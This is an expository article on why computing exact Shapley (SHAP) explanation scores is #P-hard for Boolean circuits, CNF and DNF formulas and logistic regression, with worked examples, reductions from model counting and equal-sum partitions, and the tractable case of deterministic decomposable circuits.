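# Hardness results for exact Shapley explanations of neural networks and linear classifiers

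## What is an exact Shapley explanation, and what does "#P-hard" mean?

A Shapley explanation accounts for a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a numerical score. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the scores show how much features such as the applicant's income, age and recent credit inquiries each contributed to the rejection. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, in which Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, argued that Shapley's rule is the right way to choose the scores in that form, and named the resulting scores SHAP values (for "SHapley Additive exPlanations").

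An exact Shapley explanation is the list of scores that the Shapley definition gives, whereas much of the software in use only estimates them. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for arbitrary models, scales well but offers no formal guarantee on its output, as Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Researchers have proved that computing the exact scores is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard") for logical formulas, logistic regression and neural networks. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, a task for which nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the formulas grow.

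### The SHAP score

Take a model f with n features and an input x whose prediction f(x) needs explaining. A coalition S is a set of features held at the values they have in x. The value function v gives each coalition a number, namely the model's expected output when the other features are random:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\,]$$

Here z is a random input, and the condition restricts it to inputs that agree with x on every feature in S. When S contains all the features, z must equal x, so v(S) is f(x). When S is empty, v(S) is the model's average prediction.

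An average requires a probability distribution over inputs. Most of the hardness proofs use a product distribution, in which all features are independent: each binary feature has its own probability of being 1, and the probability of a whole input is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The uniform distribution is the case where every one of these probabilities is 1/2, so that all 2^n inputs are equally likely. Real features are rarely independent, but the assumption is common in practice because it only requires an estimate for each feature separately. It also removes an ambiguity. Some SHAP software does not condition on the features in S but pastes their values into randomly drawn inputs, which breaks any correlation with the rest. Under a product distribution there is no correlation to break, and the two value functions coincide. (A further variant, baseline SHAP, replaces the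 random values with one fixed reference input.)

The SHAP score of feature i averages the change in v that occurs when i joins a coalition:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

If the features of x are revealed one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that the features revealed before i are exactly those in S. The score is therefore the average change in the expected output when feature i is revealed, taken over all n! orders.

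In any single order, the jumps add up to the whole distance from the average prediction to f(x), since each jump starts where the last one ended. Averaging over orders leaves the total unchanged, which gives the efficiency property:

$$\phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n = f(x) - v(\emptyset)$$

### A worked example

Let the classifier be (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3), with three binary features under the uniform distribution, and let the input be (1,1,1), which the classifier accepts. The formula is true exactly when x2 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x3 is 1, and the eight coalition values follow from this condition.

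| Features held at 1 | What the random features must do for output 1 | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | x2 = 1, and x1 or x3 = 1 | 3/8 |
| x1 | x2 = 1 | 1/2 |
| x2 | x1 or x3 = 1 | 3/4 |
| x3 | x2 = 1 | 1/2 |
| x1, x2 | nothing | 1 |
| x1, x3 | x2 = 1 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | nothing | 1 |
| x1, x2, x3 | nothing | 1 |

With three features, the weight in the formula is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other feature, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other features.

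Adding x1 to the empty coalition raises v from 3/8 to 1/2, a change of 1/8. Adding it to {x2} raises v from 3/4 to 1, a change of 1/4. Adding it to {x3} or {x2, x3} changes nothing. The score of x1 is therefore (1/3)(1/8) + (1/6)(1/4) = 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12. Since x1 and x3 are interchangeable in the formula, x3 has the same score.

For x2, the four changes are 3/8 (empty coalition), 1/2 (with x1), 1/2 (with x3) and 1/2 (with both). The score is (1/3)(3/8) + (1/6)(1/2) + (1/6)(1/2) + (1/3)(1/2) = 11/24.

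The three scores add up to 2/24 + 11/24 + 2/24 = 15/24 = 5/8, which equals the prediction minus the average, 1 − 3/8, as the efficiency property requires. Feature x2 scores five and a half times as much as either of the others, which makes sense because the classifier rejects every input that lacks it. Scores can also be negative. The classifier also accepts the input (0,1,1), but the same calculation gives x1 a score of −1/12 there, because learning that x1 is 0 makes acceptance less likely.

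### Why a long sum is not yet a proof

The three-feature example took eight averages, one for each coalition. With 30 features there are about a billion coalitions, and the value of each is an average over all settings of the features left out. Evaluating the model separately for every coalition and every setting takes 3^n evaluations for n features, which is 27 in the example and roughly 200 trillion for 30 features.

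It is tempting to conclude that exact scores are hard to compute, but the size of the sum only shows that one particular method is slow. Linear regression is the standard counterexample. Suppose the model is f(x) = b + w1x1 + … + wnxn and the features are independent, with means μ1, …, μn. A feature outside the coalition then contributes its weight times its mean. When feature i joins, the term wiμi becomes wixi and every other term stays as it was. The change is the same for all 2^(n−1) coalitions, and the weights in the SHAP formula add up to 1, so the entire sum collapses to

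$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mu_i)$$

Computing each score takes one subtraction and one multiplication. Lundberg and Lee call this result Linear SHAP and credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with noting it earlier. To get the prediction, the scores must be added to the mean prediction, b + w1μ1 + … + wnμn, rather than to the constant b, which Lundberg and Lee give as the starting value. For f(x) = 1 + 3x1 − 2x2 on the input (1,1) under the uniform distribution, the scores are 1.5 and −1. Adding them to the mean prediction of 1.5 gives the correct output, 2, whereas adding them to b gives 1.5.

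The collapse depends on independence, because with correlated features, fixing one value would also shift the expected values of the others. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) considered a model that outputs a single feature, under a naive Bayes distribution in which all the other features depend only on that one. They proved that even in this case, deciding whether a score exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

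The number of terms in a sum doesn't determine how hard it is to compute. The determinant and the permanent of an n × n matrix are both sums of n! products, one for each permutation, or about 2.4 quintillion products for a 20 × 20 matrix. The only difference is that the determinant gives each product a plus or minus sign. Yet the determinant has a fast algorithm, while the permanent is among the hardest counting problems (Arora and Barak, *Computational Complexity*, 2007). Showing that a sum like the SHAP formula has no shortcut therefore requires connecting it to a problem already strongly believed to be hard.

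### Counting problems and #P

For SHAP scores, that problem is model counting, or #SAT, the problem of finding how many assignments of 0 and 1 to a Boolean formula's variables make it true. Under the uniform distribution, the average prediction of a yes-or-no classifier is the number of inputs it accepts divided by the total number of inputs, 2^n. The classifier in the example accepts three of its eight inputs, so its average prediction is 3/8. By the efficiency property, the SHAP scores for an input sum to the classifier's prediction on that input minus this average, so the count can be computed from the scores.

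The class #P, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979, contains the problems of counting solutions that can be checked in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. #SAT belongs to #P because checking an assignment only requires substituting it into the formula. Counting the perfect matchings in a graph is also in #P, because it is easy to check that a proposed matching pairs up every node exactly once.

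Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A Cook reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm for A that may call a solver for B many times, with each call counting as a single step. If such a reduction exists, a fast solver for B would give a fast solver for A, so B is at least as hard as A. Multiple calls let a proof use the solver to evaluate a polynomial at several points and then recover its coefficients, which contain the desired count. According to the textbook chapter *#P-completeness*, most proofs in the field use this technique.

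A problem is #P-hard if every problem in #P has a Cook reduction to it. It is #P-complete if it is also in #P, as #SAT is. Computing SHAP scores is usually called #P-hard rather than #P-complete because the scores can be fractional or negative, whereas problems in #P have whole-number answers. To prove that computing SHAP scores is #P-hard for some kind of model, it is enough to reduce one known #P-hard counting problem to it, because reductions can be chained.

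#P-hardness means that a fast algorithm for exact SHAP scores would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. Most researchers believe that is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so #P-hardness does not completely rule out a fast algorithm for exact SHAP scores.

### How #P-hardness compares with NP-hardness

Problems in the better-known class NP are about whether a solution exists rather than how many there are. One example is deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. *Verified SHAP* (2026), a paper on provable bounds for the scores of neural networks, describes #P-hardness as generally considered "harder" than NP-hardness. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, because anyone who knows the number of solutions knows whether there are any. It is not known whether the converse holds, so counting could remain hard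 even if every NP problem turned out to be easy.

Two results give good reason to think the gap is large. Toda's theorem (1989) shows that a solver for #SAT would make it possible to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. This hierarchy is a series of classes that starts with NP and allows more and more alternations of "there exists" and "for all". Counting can also be hard when finding a solution is trivial. A monotone 2CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of two variables with no negations, such as (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3). Setting every variable to 1 always satisfies such a formula, but counting all its satisfying assignments is #P-complete.

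### What counts as the size of the input

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, which depends on how the model is written down. In the SHAP results, the input consists of the instance to be explained, the distribution, and the model, written out as the clauses of a formula, the gates of a circuit, or the weights of a regression or a network. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, specify that probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators written in binary.

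Given a full table of the model's outputs, which has 2^n rows, an algorithm could count the accepted inputs in one pass, in time proportional to the table's length. The difficulty arises because models are usually much shorter than their tables. A linear model with 50 features and positive whole-number weights of up to one million needs only about 1,000 binary digits for its weights, while its table of outputs on binary inputs has more than a quadrillion rows.

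Binary also represents very large weights with few digits. One million takes 20 digits and one trillion takes 40. An algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the weights themselves can therefore take exponential time relative to the length of the input, which matters later for logistic regression.

### Who raised the question

In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) wanted to compare SHAP with their own explanation score, RESP, on credit data. They proved that computing exact SHAP scores under a product distribution is #P-hard, even when the classifier is a monotone 2CNF formula. The paper describes the reduction as going from SHAP scores to counting, which is the wrong direction, but the argument that follows is sound and uses a SHAP solver to obtain a count. For the experiment, they fell back on the empirical distribution,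 in which the only possible inputs are the rows of the dataset. Their algorithm still took exponential time in the worst case, but it could handle up to 30 attributes.

Two papers at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) then studied the question in general. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that, under product distributions, computing a model's scores and computing its expected output are equally hard, up to polynomial factors. They also proved that exact scores are #P-hard in general under the empirical distribution, so Bertossi's fallback does not avoid the hardness in the worst case. Arenas and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for a broad family of Boolean circuits that includes decision trees. The longer version of their paper also proves that, for some simple formulas, even approximating the scores well is intractable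 under standard complexity assumptions.

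## Why are exact scores for circuits, DNF and CNF formulas as hard as counting?

The SHAP scores for a single prediction contain enough information to recover how many inputs the model accepts overall. Lemma 7 in Arenas and colleagues turns this into an equation. Let M be a classifier that answers 0 or 1 on n binary features, and let #SAT(M) be the number of inputs it accepts. Under the uniform distribution, the scores φ1, …, φn for M's prediction on any input x satisfy

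$$\#\mathrm{SAT}(M) = 2^n\left(M(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i\right)$$

By the efficiency property, the scores add up to M(x) minus M's average output, which is #SAT(M)/2^n. Solving for #SAT(M) gives the lemma.

For the classifier (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3) and the input (1,1,1), the scores added up to 5/8. The lemma gives 8 × (1 − 5/8) = 3 accepted inputs, which are (1,1,0), (0,1,1) and (1,1,1). Any other input leads to the same count. For example, the classifier rejects (1,0,1), where the scores 1/24, −11/24 and 1/24 add up to −3/8, and 8 × (0 + 3/8) is again 3.

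Arenas and colleagues work through a slightly larger example, a toy classifier for conference submissions. It accepts a paper that follows the guidelines and has either a deep theoretical result or both a new framework and nice applications. For a paper that has everything except the deep result, they obtain scores of 23/64 for the guidelines, −9/64 for the missing result, and 15/64 each for the framework and the applications. These scores sum to 44/64, so the classifier must accept 16 × (1 − 44/64) = 5 of the 16 possible papers. Counting directly gives the same total, with four accepted papers that have a deep result and one that doesn't.

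### From the lemma to a hardness proof

The lemma is a Cook reduction from model counting to SHAP scores. To count the inputs that M accepts, an algorithm picks any input, such as all zeros, and calls the solver once for each feature. It then evaluates M on that input, subtracts the sum of the scores from the result and multiplies the difference by 2^n. These steps take polynomial time, because multiplying by 2^n only shifts a binary number by n places and the scores are short enough to write down. Each score is a fraction whose denominator divides n! × 2^n, which has about 138 binary digits for 30 features.

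The lemma requires only that a single prediction M(x) be computable in polynomial time, a condition Arenas and colleagues call mild. Formulas, circuits, decision trees and neural networks all meet it. The condition would fail only for a model where computing a single prediction was already a hard problem.

The reduction counts the inputs that M accepts by using scores for M itself. So if counting is #P-hard for some class of classifiers, computing scores is #P-hard for that same class, however narrow it is. Bertossi and colleagues had used a special case of this argument for monotone 2CNF formulas. They explained the all-ones input, which every such formula accepts, so the prediction was always 1.

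The reduction depends on the scores being exact. The count is a whole number, so recovering it requires the sum of the scores to be accurate to within less than half of 1/2^n. With 30 features, an error of 0.001 in the sum changes the count by about a million. The lemma therefore does not rule out an efficient algorithm that estimates scores to a few decimal places, and ruling out good estimates takes different proofs.

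### When averages are easy to compute

The lemma shifts the question to why counting is hard. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. It is like a formula, except that several gates can use the result of the same gate. A natural way to find a circuit's average output is to work upwards from the variables, computing each gate's average from the averages of its inputs.

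This always works for a NOT gate, since the average of NOT g is one minus the average of g. For an OR gate, adding the averages of the branches gives the right answer if no input makes two branches true at once. For an AND gate, multiplying the averages gives the right answer if the branches are independent. Under a product distribution, branches are independent whenever they share no variable.

Both shortcuts can fail on small formulas. In (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3), each branch is true for 1/4 of the inputs. Adding gives 1/2, but the correct average is 3/8, because the input (1,1,1) makes both branches true and the addition counts it twice. In (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), each clause is true for 3/4 of the inputs. Multiplying gives 9/16, but the formula is true for five of the eight inputs, or 10/16. The clauses share x2, so when one is true, the other is more likely to be true.

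Arenas and colleagues study these two properties. A circuit is deterministic if no input makes two branches of the same OR gate true, and decomposable if the branches of each AND gate share no variables. The first formula above is decomposable but not deterministic. The second is neither, because x2 appears in both branches of the AND gate and an input with x1 = x2 = 1 makes both branches of the first OR gate true.

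### Theorem 6: one property is not enough

Arenas and colleagues prove in Theorem 6 that computing exact SHAP scores under the uniform distribution is #P-hard for decomposable circuits that need not be deterministic and for deterministic circuits that need not be decomposable.

The proof starts from arbitrary Boolean circuits, for which counting accepted inputs is #P-hard. It then uses De Morgan's laws, which express each of AND and OR through the other:

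- a AND b is equivalent to NOT (NOT a OR NOT b).
- a OR b is equivalent to NOT (NOT a AND NOT b).

For the decomposable case, take any circuit C and use the first law to replace every AND gate. The example classifier becomes

NOT (NOT x1 OR NOT x2) OR NOT (NOT x2 OR NOT x3).

The new circuit accepts the same inputs as C and is only slightly larger, since each replacement adds one NOT gate per branch and one on top. Decomposability restricts only AND gates, and the new circuit has none, so it is decomposable. An algorithm that computed exact scores for decomposable circuits would therefore work on this circuit, and by Lemma 7, its scores would give the number of inputs that C accepts. Since C was arbitrary, computing exact scores for decomposable circuits is at least as hard as counting accepted inputs for all circuits.

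The deterministic case runs the same way with the second law, which removes every OR gate. The example becomes

NOT (NOT (x1 AND x2) AND NOT (x2 AND x3)).

Determinism only restricts OR gates, and none remain. The top AND gate has x2 in both branches, so the circuit is not decomposable.

### Is the proof a trick with negations?

A sceptical reader may object that the rewritten circuits meet the definitions only technically, because NOT (NOT a OR NOT b) computes the same function as a AND b. If NOT could be applied only to variables, this rewriting would be impossible, and the problem might no longer be hard.

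Computing exact scores remains hard under this restriction, and DNF formulas show this for the decomposable case. A DNF formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of literals (variables or their negations). We can delete repeated literals within a term, and delete any term that contains both a variable and its negation. The branches of each AND gate are then different variables, so the circuit is decomposable and has negations only on variables. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of the work, proves the decomposable case this way, using a 1983 paper by Provan and Ball for the hardness of counting DNF solutions.

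As with monotone 2CNF, finding one solution of a DNF formula is easy, because making every literal in any one term true satisfies the formula. Counting the solutions is hard because terms can overlap, and this hardness follows from that of counting CNF solutions. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of a CNF formula is a DNF formula of the same length. For example, the negation of (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) is (NOT x1 AND NOT x2) OR (NOT x2 AND NOT x3). The CNF formula accepts five of the eight inputs and the DNF formula accepts the other three. With n variables, the two counts add up to 2^n, so any method for counting DNF solutions can also be used to count CNF solutions.

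Negating a classifier changes the value of every coalition from v to 1 − v, so every score keeps its magnitude and changes its sign. Because negating a CNF formula gives a DNF formula of the same size, and vice versa, exact scores are equally hard to compute for both.

The same observation shows that one proposed repair of SHAP leaves the scores #P-hard to compute for CNF and DNF formulas. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the usual value function can give features with no influence on a prediction more importance than the most influential ones. They base alternative value functions on a similarity test, which outputs 1 when a random input receives the same prediction as the input being explained, and 0 otherwise. If the value function is the average of this test, the scores of a yes-or-no classifier can change only in sign, because the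 test is identical to the classifier when the prediction is 1 and to its negation when the prediction is 0.

For deterministic circuits, a different rewriting avoids internal negations. Take a CNF formula and replace each clause (a OR b) by

a OR (NOT a AND b).

The two expressions are equivalent, since if a is false, both reduce to b. The branches of the new OR gate can't both be true, because one requires a and the other requires NOT a. Since a is a literal, NOT a is one too, and the negations stay on the variables. Applying this to each clause of (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) gives

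(x1 OR (NOT x1 AND x2)) AND (x2 OR (NOT x2 AND x3)).

Every OR gate is now deterministic, and addition gives the correct average for each clause, 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The small AND gates inside the clauses are decomposable, but the top AND gate is not, because it joins clauses that share x2. Counting the satisfying assignments of CNF formulas with two literals per clause is #P-hard, so by Lemma 7, computing scores for these deterministic circuits is #P-hard too.

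This two-literal rewriting is an illustration and does not appear in the published proof. The appendix of the conference version starts from three-literal clauses and replaces each with an OR of seven conjunctions, one for each way to satisfy the clause. The two-literal pattern also extends to longer clauses. For example, a OR b OR c becomes a OR (NOT a AND b) OR (NOT a AND NOT b AND c), which has three conjunctions instead of seven.

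### How simple can the hard formulas be?

Exact scores are hard to compute even for very simple formulas, such as the monotone 2CNF formulas of Bertossi and colleagues. Van den Broeck and colleagues note that the scores are also hard to compute for monotone 2DNF formulas, in which each term is an AND of two unnegated variables.

Each of these 2CNF formulas corresponds to a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. An input satisfies the formula exactly when the variables it sets to 1 include at least one end of every edge. Such a set is called a vertex cover, so the number of accepted inputs equals the number of vertex covers of the graph. For example, (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) corresponds to the path x1 – x2 – x3, which has five vertex covers.

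The same graph also describes a monotone 2DNF formula, with an AND for each edge and an OR between them. For the path, this is the original example, (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3). The formula rejects an input if no edge has both ends set to 1. Swapping the zeros and ones in such an input gives a vertex cover, and swapping them in a vertex cover gives a rejected input. The DNF formula therefore rejects as many inputs as the CNF formula accepts. The numbers of inputs the two formulas accept again add up to 2^n (3 + 5 = 8 for the path), so a fast counting method for either kind of formula would give one for the other.

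Counting stays #P-hard under the uniform distribution even when the graph is restricted so that the variables fall into two groups and each clause takes one variable from each group, a result Van den Broeck and colleagues cite from Provan and Ball. The path has this form, with x1 and x3 in one group and x2 in the other. By Lemma 7, exact SHAP scores are #P-hard for these formulas too. Both problems are easy when each clause has only one variable, because the formula is then a single AND of variables and accepts exactly one input.

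Counting is easy for some formulas of this kind. One example is the chain (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) AND so on up to xn. If xn is 1, the last clause holds, and the first n − 1 variables only have to satisfy the shorter chain. If xn is 0, the variable before it must be 1, and only the chain on the first n − 2 variables remains. The number of accepted inputs is therefore the sum of the numbers for the two shorter chains, which gives 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on. For 30 variables, 28 additions show that the formula accepts 2,178,309 of about a billion inputs.

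The chain is easy because its graph is a line. Van den Broeck and colleagues list a more general class, CNF formulas with bounded treewidth, for which exact scores take polynomial time. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and the class contains formulas whose treewidth stays below a fixed limit. The #P-hardness of monotone 2CNF therefore comes from formulas whose treewidth has no such limit.

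### Circuits with both properties

When a circuit is both deterministic and decomposable, exact scores take polynomial time under any product distribution. The algorithm of Arenas and colleagues moves up the circuit and stores one number per coalition size at each gate, which is the sum of the gate's expected outputs over all coalitions of that size. Determinism lets the algorithm add these numbers at OR gates, after adjusting for variables that appear in only one branch. Decomposability lets it multiply them at AND gates, combining the possible ways to split a coalition between the two branches. The number of arithmetic operations is at most proportional to the size of the circuit times n². Decision trees qualify because an input follows only one path from the root to a leaf. So do disjoint DNF formulas, in which no two terms can be true together. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations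 under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) shows that both remain tractable under Markovian distributions, which allow some dependence between features. Allowing terms to overlap, as general DNF formulas do, makes exact scores #P-hard.

Whether exact scores are easy to compute can depend on how the classifier is written. The formula (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3) is not deterministic, but the equivalent x2 AND (x1 OR (NOT x1 AND x3)) is both deterministic and decomposable, so its average can be computed directly as 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 3/8. Every Boolean function has a circuit with both properties, such as an OR with a separate term for each accepted input, but that circuit may have exponentially many terms. If there were a fast way to translate every DNF formula into a circuit with both properties, every counting problem in #P would be easy. Researchers do translate particular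 models this way, including small neural networks, but the translation can take a lot of computation.

### Scores are no harder than averages

Lemma 7 shows that exact scores are at least as hard as counting. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that they are not much harder, even though a score combines averages for exponentially many coalitions. Under product distributions, an algorithm that computes a model's expected output can also produce its SHAP scores. For a model with n binary features, 2n expectation queries per score are enough, all on the same model but with different feature probabilities. Exact scores and expected outputs are therefore equally hard up to polynomial factors, so for Boolean classifiers, exact scores are hard to compute only when counting is hard. The equivalence also holds for real-valued models and for features with any finite number of values.

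The proof relies on the fact that a coalition's weight in the SHAP formula depends only on its size. The score of feature i can therefore be computed from the sum V_k of the coalition values for each size k, taken once with feature i fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0.

Random coalitions reveal these sums. For each of the other n − 1 features, toss a coin that comes up heads with probability q. On heads, hold the feature at its value in x, and on tails, draw it at random as usual. If the feature is 1 in x and normally has probability p of being 1, it now has probability q + (1 − q)p. The features are still independent, so this is just another product distribution, and a single expectation query gives the average value of a random coalition. Since a particular coalition of size k comes up with probability q^k (1 − q)^(n−1−k), the query returns

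$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} q^k(1-q)^{n-1-k}\,V_k$$

Repeating the query with n different values of q gives n linear equations for the n unknown sums, and these equations always have exactly one solution. #P-hardness proofs typically use this interpolation technique, but here it computes scores from expectations.

For x1 in the running example, with input (1,1,1), the values 0, 1/2 and 1 for q are enough. Fixing x1 at 1 reduces the classifier to x2, and fixing it at 0 reduces it to x2 AND x3.

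| x1 fixed at | Query with q = 0 | q = 1/2 | q = 1 | V_0 | V_1 | V_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 9/16 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The queries with q = 0 and q = 1 give V_0 and V_2 directly. At q = 1/2, all four coalitions are equally likely, so four times the answer is V_0 + V_1 + V_2. In the second row, for example, V_1 = 9/4 − 1/4 − 1 = 1.

Subtracting the second row from the first gives differences of 1/4, 1/2 and 0. When x1 joins a coalition, it moves from a random value to 1. Half the time that value is already 1, so the changes in v are half the differences, or 1/8, 1/4 and 0. With the usual weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, the score is 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/12, which matches the result from the full table of coalitions.

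The answers to these queries are weighted counts, because the inputs are no longer equally likely. Sometimes an ordinary count can replace a weighted one. At q = 1/2, each free variable in the example is 1 with probability 3/4, and an OR of two new variables is true for three of their four assignments. Replacing each variable in x2 AND x3 with such an OR gives (a OR b) AND (c OR d), which is true for 9 of its 16 inputs, matching the 9/16 in the table. *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back* (2023) proves that computing a related Shapley value from database research is equivalent to ordinary counting. The result applies to every class of Boolean functions that still contains a function after its variables are replaced with ORs of new variables.

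The equivalence between scores and averages does not hold for approximation. In 1989, Karp and colleagues gave a randomized algorithm that quickly estimates the number of solutions of a DNF formula to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues proved that no comparable algorithm exists for the SHAP scores of DNF formulas unless NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly with errors only when the correct answer is "yes". Most researchers believe the two classes differ.

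## Why is logistic regression hard when linear regression is easy?

Logistic regression starts from the same weighted sum as linear regression, z = w0 + w1x1 + … + wnxn. It then passes the sum through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at z = 0. The result is the model's probability that the answer is 1. To get a yes-or-no answer, one can answer 1 whenever this probability is at least 1/2, which happens exactly when z is at least 0.

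A single trained model therefore has three outputs that a SHAP score could explain. The first is the sum z, called the log-odds because it equals the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. The other two are the probability and the label, 0 or 1. Under a product distribution, each exact score for the log-odds takes one subtraction and one multiplication, as for any linear model. Computing exact scores for either the probability or the label is #P-hard, even under the uniform distribution.

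### One model, three sets of scores

Take the model z = 10x1 + 20x2 + 30x3 − 35 under the uniform distribution, and explain the input (1,1,1).

| Output | Value for (1,1,1) | Average | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 25 | −5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Probability | 1.0000 | 0.3758 | 0.0828 | 0.0853 | 0.4561 |
| Label | 1 | 0.3750 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.4583 |

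The first row follows from the formula wi(xi − μi), with every mean equal to 1/2. The middle row comes from averaging the probability, for each coalition, over all settings of the missing features. The last row explains the label, which is 1 when x3 is 1 and at least one of x1 and x2 is 1. This is the earlier classifier (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3) with x2 and x3 swapped, so the scores are 1/12, 1/12 and 11/24.

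On the log-odds scale (first row), x2 counts for twice as much as x1, but on the probability scale (second row) the two are almost equal, because either of them, together with x3, is enough to push the probability above 0.99. Applying the logistic function to the first row does not give the second. The average log-odds are −5, and σ(−5) is 0.0067, but the average probability is 0.3758. Exact scores for the log-odds take very little computation, but they don't measure how much each feature added to the probability.

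The expected log-odds rise by 5 whenever x1 joins a coalition, but the rise in expected probability depends on the coalition. It is 0.124 for the empty coalition, 0.002 for {x2}, 0.247 for {x3}, and less than a millionth for {x2, x3}. The Shapley sum for the probability therefore does not reduce to a single term, as it does for the log-odds.

### Theorem 5: counting equal-sum partitions

Theorem 5 of Van den Broeck and colleagues states that computing the average output of a logistic regression model under the uniform distribution is #P-hard. By the efficiency property, computing its SHAP scores is also #P-hard. In the journal version, which gives the full proof as Theorem 6, Van den Broeck and colleagues note that their logistic regression function outputs "probabilities, not data labels", so the label case needs a separate argument, given below.

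The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers k1, …, kn into two parts with equal sums. No such split exists if the total is odd, so let the total be 2c. The task is to count the subsets that add up to c, which is #P-hard. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, c is 3 and the count is 2, because {3} and {1, 2} both add up to 3. The count includes both halves of each split.

Now build a logistic regression model with one binary feature per number and the weights

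$$w_i = m\,k_i, \qquad w_0 = -\frac{m}{2} - mc,$$

where m is a number still to choose. Each input selects a subset S of the numbers, namely those whose features are 1, and its log-odds are

$$z = m\left(\sum_{i \in S} k_i - c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If m is large, the probability is close to 0 for subsets with a sum of c or less and close to 1 for subsets with a sum of c + 1 or more.

Each subset can be paired with its complement, the set of numbers left over. If the subset adds up to c, so does the complement. Both then have log-odds of −m/2, and their probabilities add up to almost 0. In every other pair, one set adds up to at least c + 1 and the other to at most c − 1, so their probabilities add up to almost 1. Each pair that solves the partition problem therefore lowers the total over all subsets by about 1.

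The term −m/2 in w0 creates this gap. Without it, the model's threshold would be c, so both halves of an equal split would get probability σ(0) = 1/2 and add up to 1 like every other pair. The term moves the threshold half a unit above c, so both halves fall below it.

For k = (1,2,3) and m = 10, the weights are 10, 20 and 30, and w0 is −5 − 30 = −35. This is the model from the table above.

| Subset and complement | Sums | Probabilities | Total for the pair |
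|---|---|---|---|
| { } and {1,2,3} | 0 and 6 | 0.0000 and 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| {1} and {2,3} | 1 and 5 | 0.0000 and 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| {2} and {1,3} | 2 and 4 | 0.0000 and 0.9933 | 0.9933 |
| {3} and {1,2} | 3 and 3 | 0.0067 and 0.0067 | 0.0134 |

The eight probabilities add up to 3.0067, which makes the average 0.37584.

To recover the count from the average, suppose for a moment that every pair added up to exactly 0 or exactly 1. Write P for the set of subsets with sum c, |P| for their number, and E[F] for the average output. The total of all 2^n probabilities would be the number of pairs that do not solve the problem, (2^n − |P|)/2, and solving for |P| would give 2^n − 2^(n+1) E[F]. The true totals are slightly off. Let ε = 2^−(n+3), and choose m so large that 2σ(−m/2) is at most ε. Then each pair is off by at most ε, and the errors shift the result by at most 2^n × ε = 1/8. Since |P|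 is a whole number, rounding recovers it. The published formula makes the result a slight underestimate and then rounds up:

$$|P| = \left\lceil 2^n - \frac{2^{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}[F]}{1-\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

In the example, ε is 1/64, or about 0.0156, and 2σ(−5) is about 0.0134, so m = 10 meets the condition and is the smallest whole number that does. The formula gives 8 − 16 × 0.37584/(63/64), or about 1.891, which we round up to get the 2 subsets.

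A solver for SHAP scores gives the same answer, because the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. For (1,1,1), the three probability scores add up to 0.6242 and the prediction is 1.0000 to four decimal places, so the average is 0.3758. An algorithm for exact scores could therefore be used to count the equal-sum partitions of any list of numbers.

The factor m makes the logistic curve steep enough to separate the two kinds of pair. With m = 1, the pair {3} and {1,2} would add up to 0.755 and the pair {2} and {1,3} to 0.805, and with many pairs such small differences would be too hard to detect in the total. The smallest suitable m is about 1.4 × (n + 4), so 145 is enough for 100 features. Multiplying by 145 lengthens each weight by only eight binary digits.

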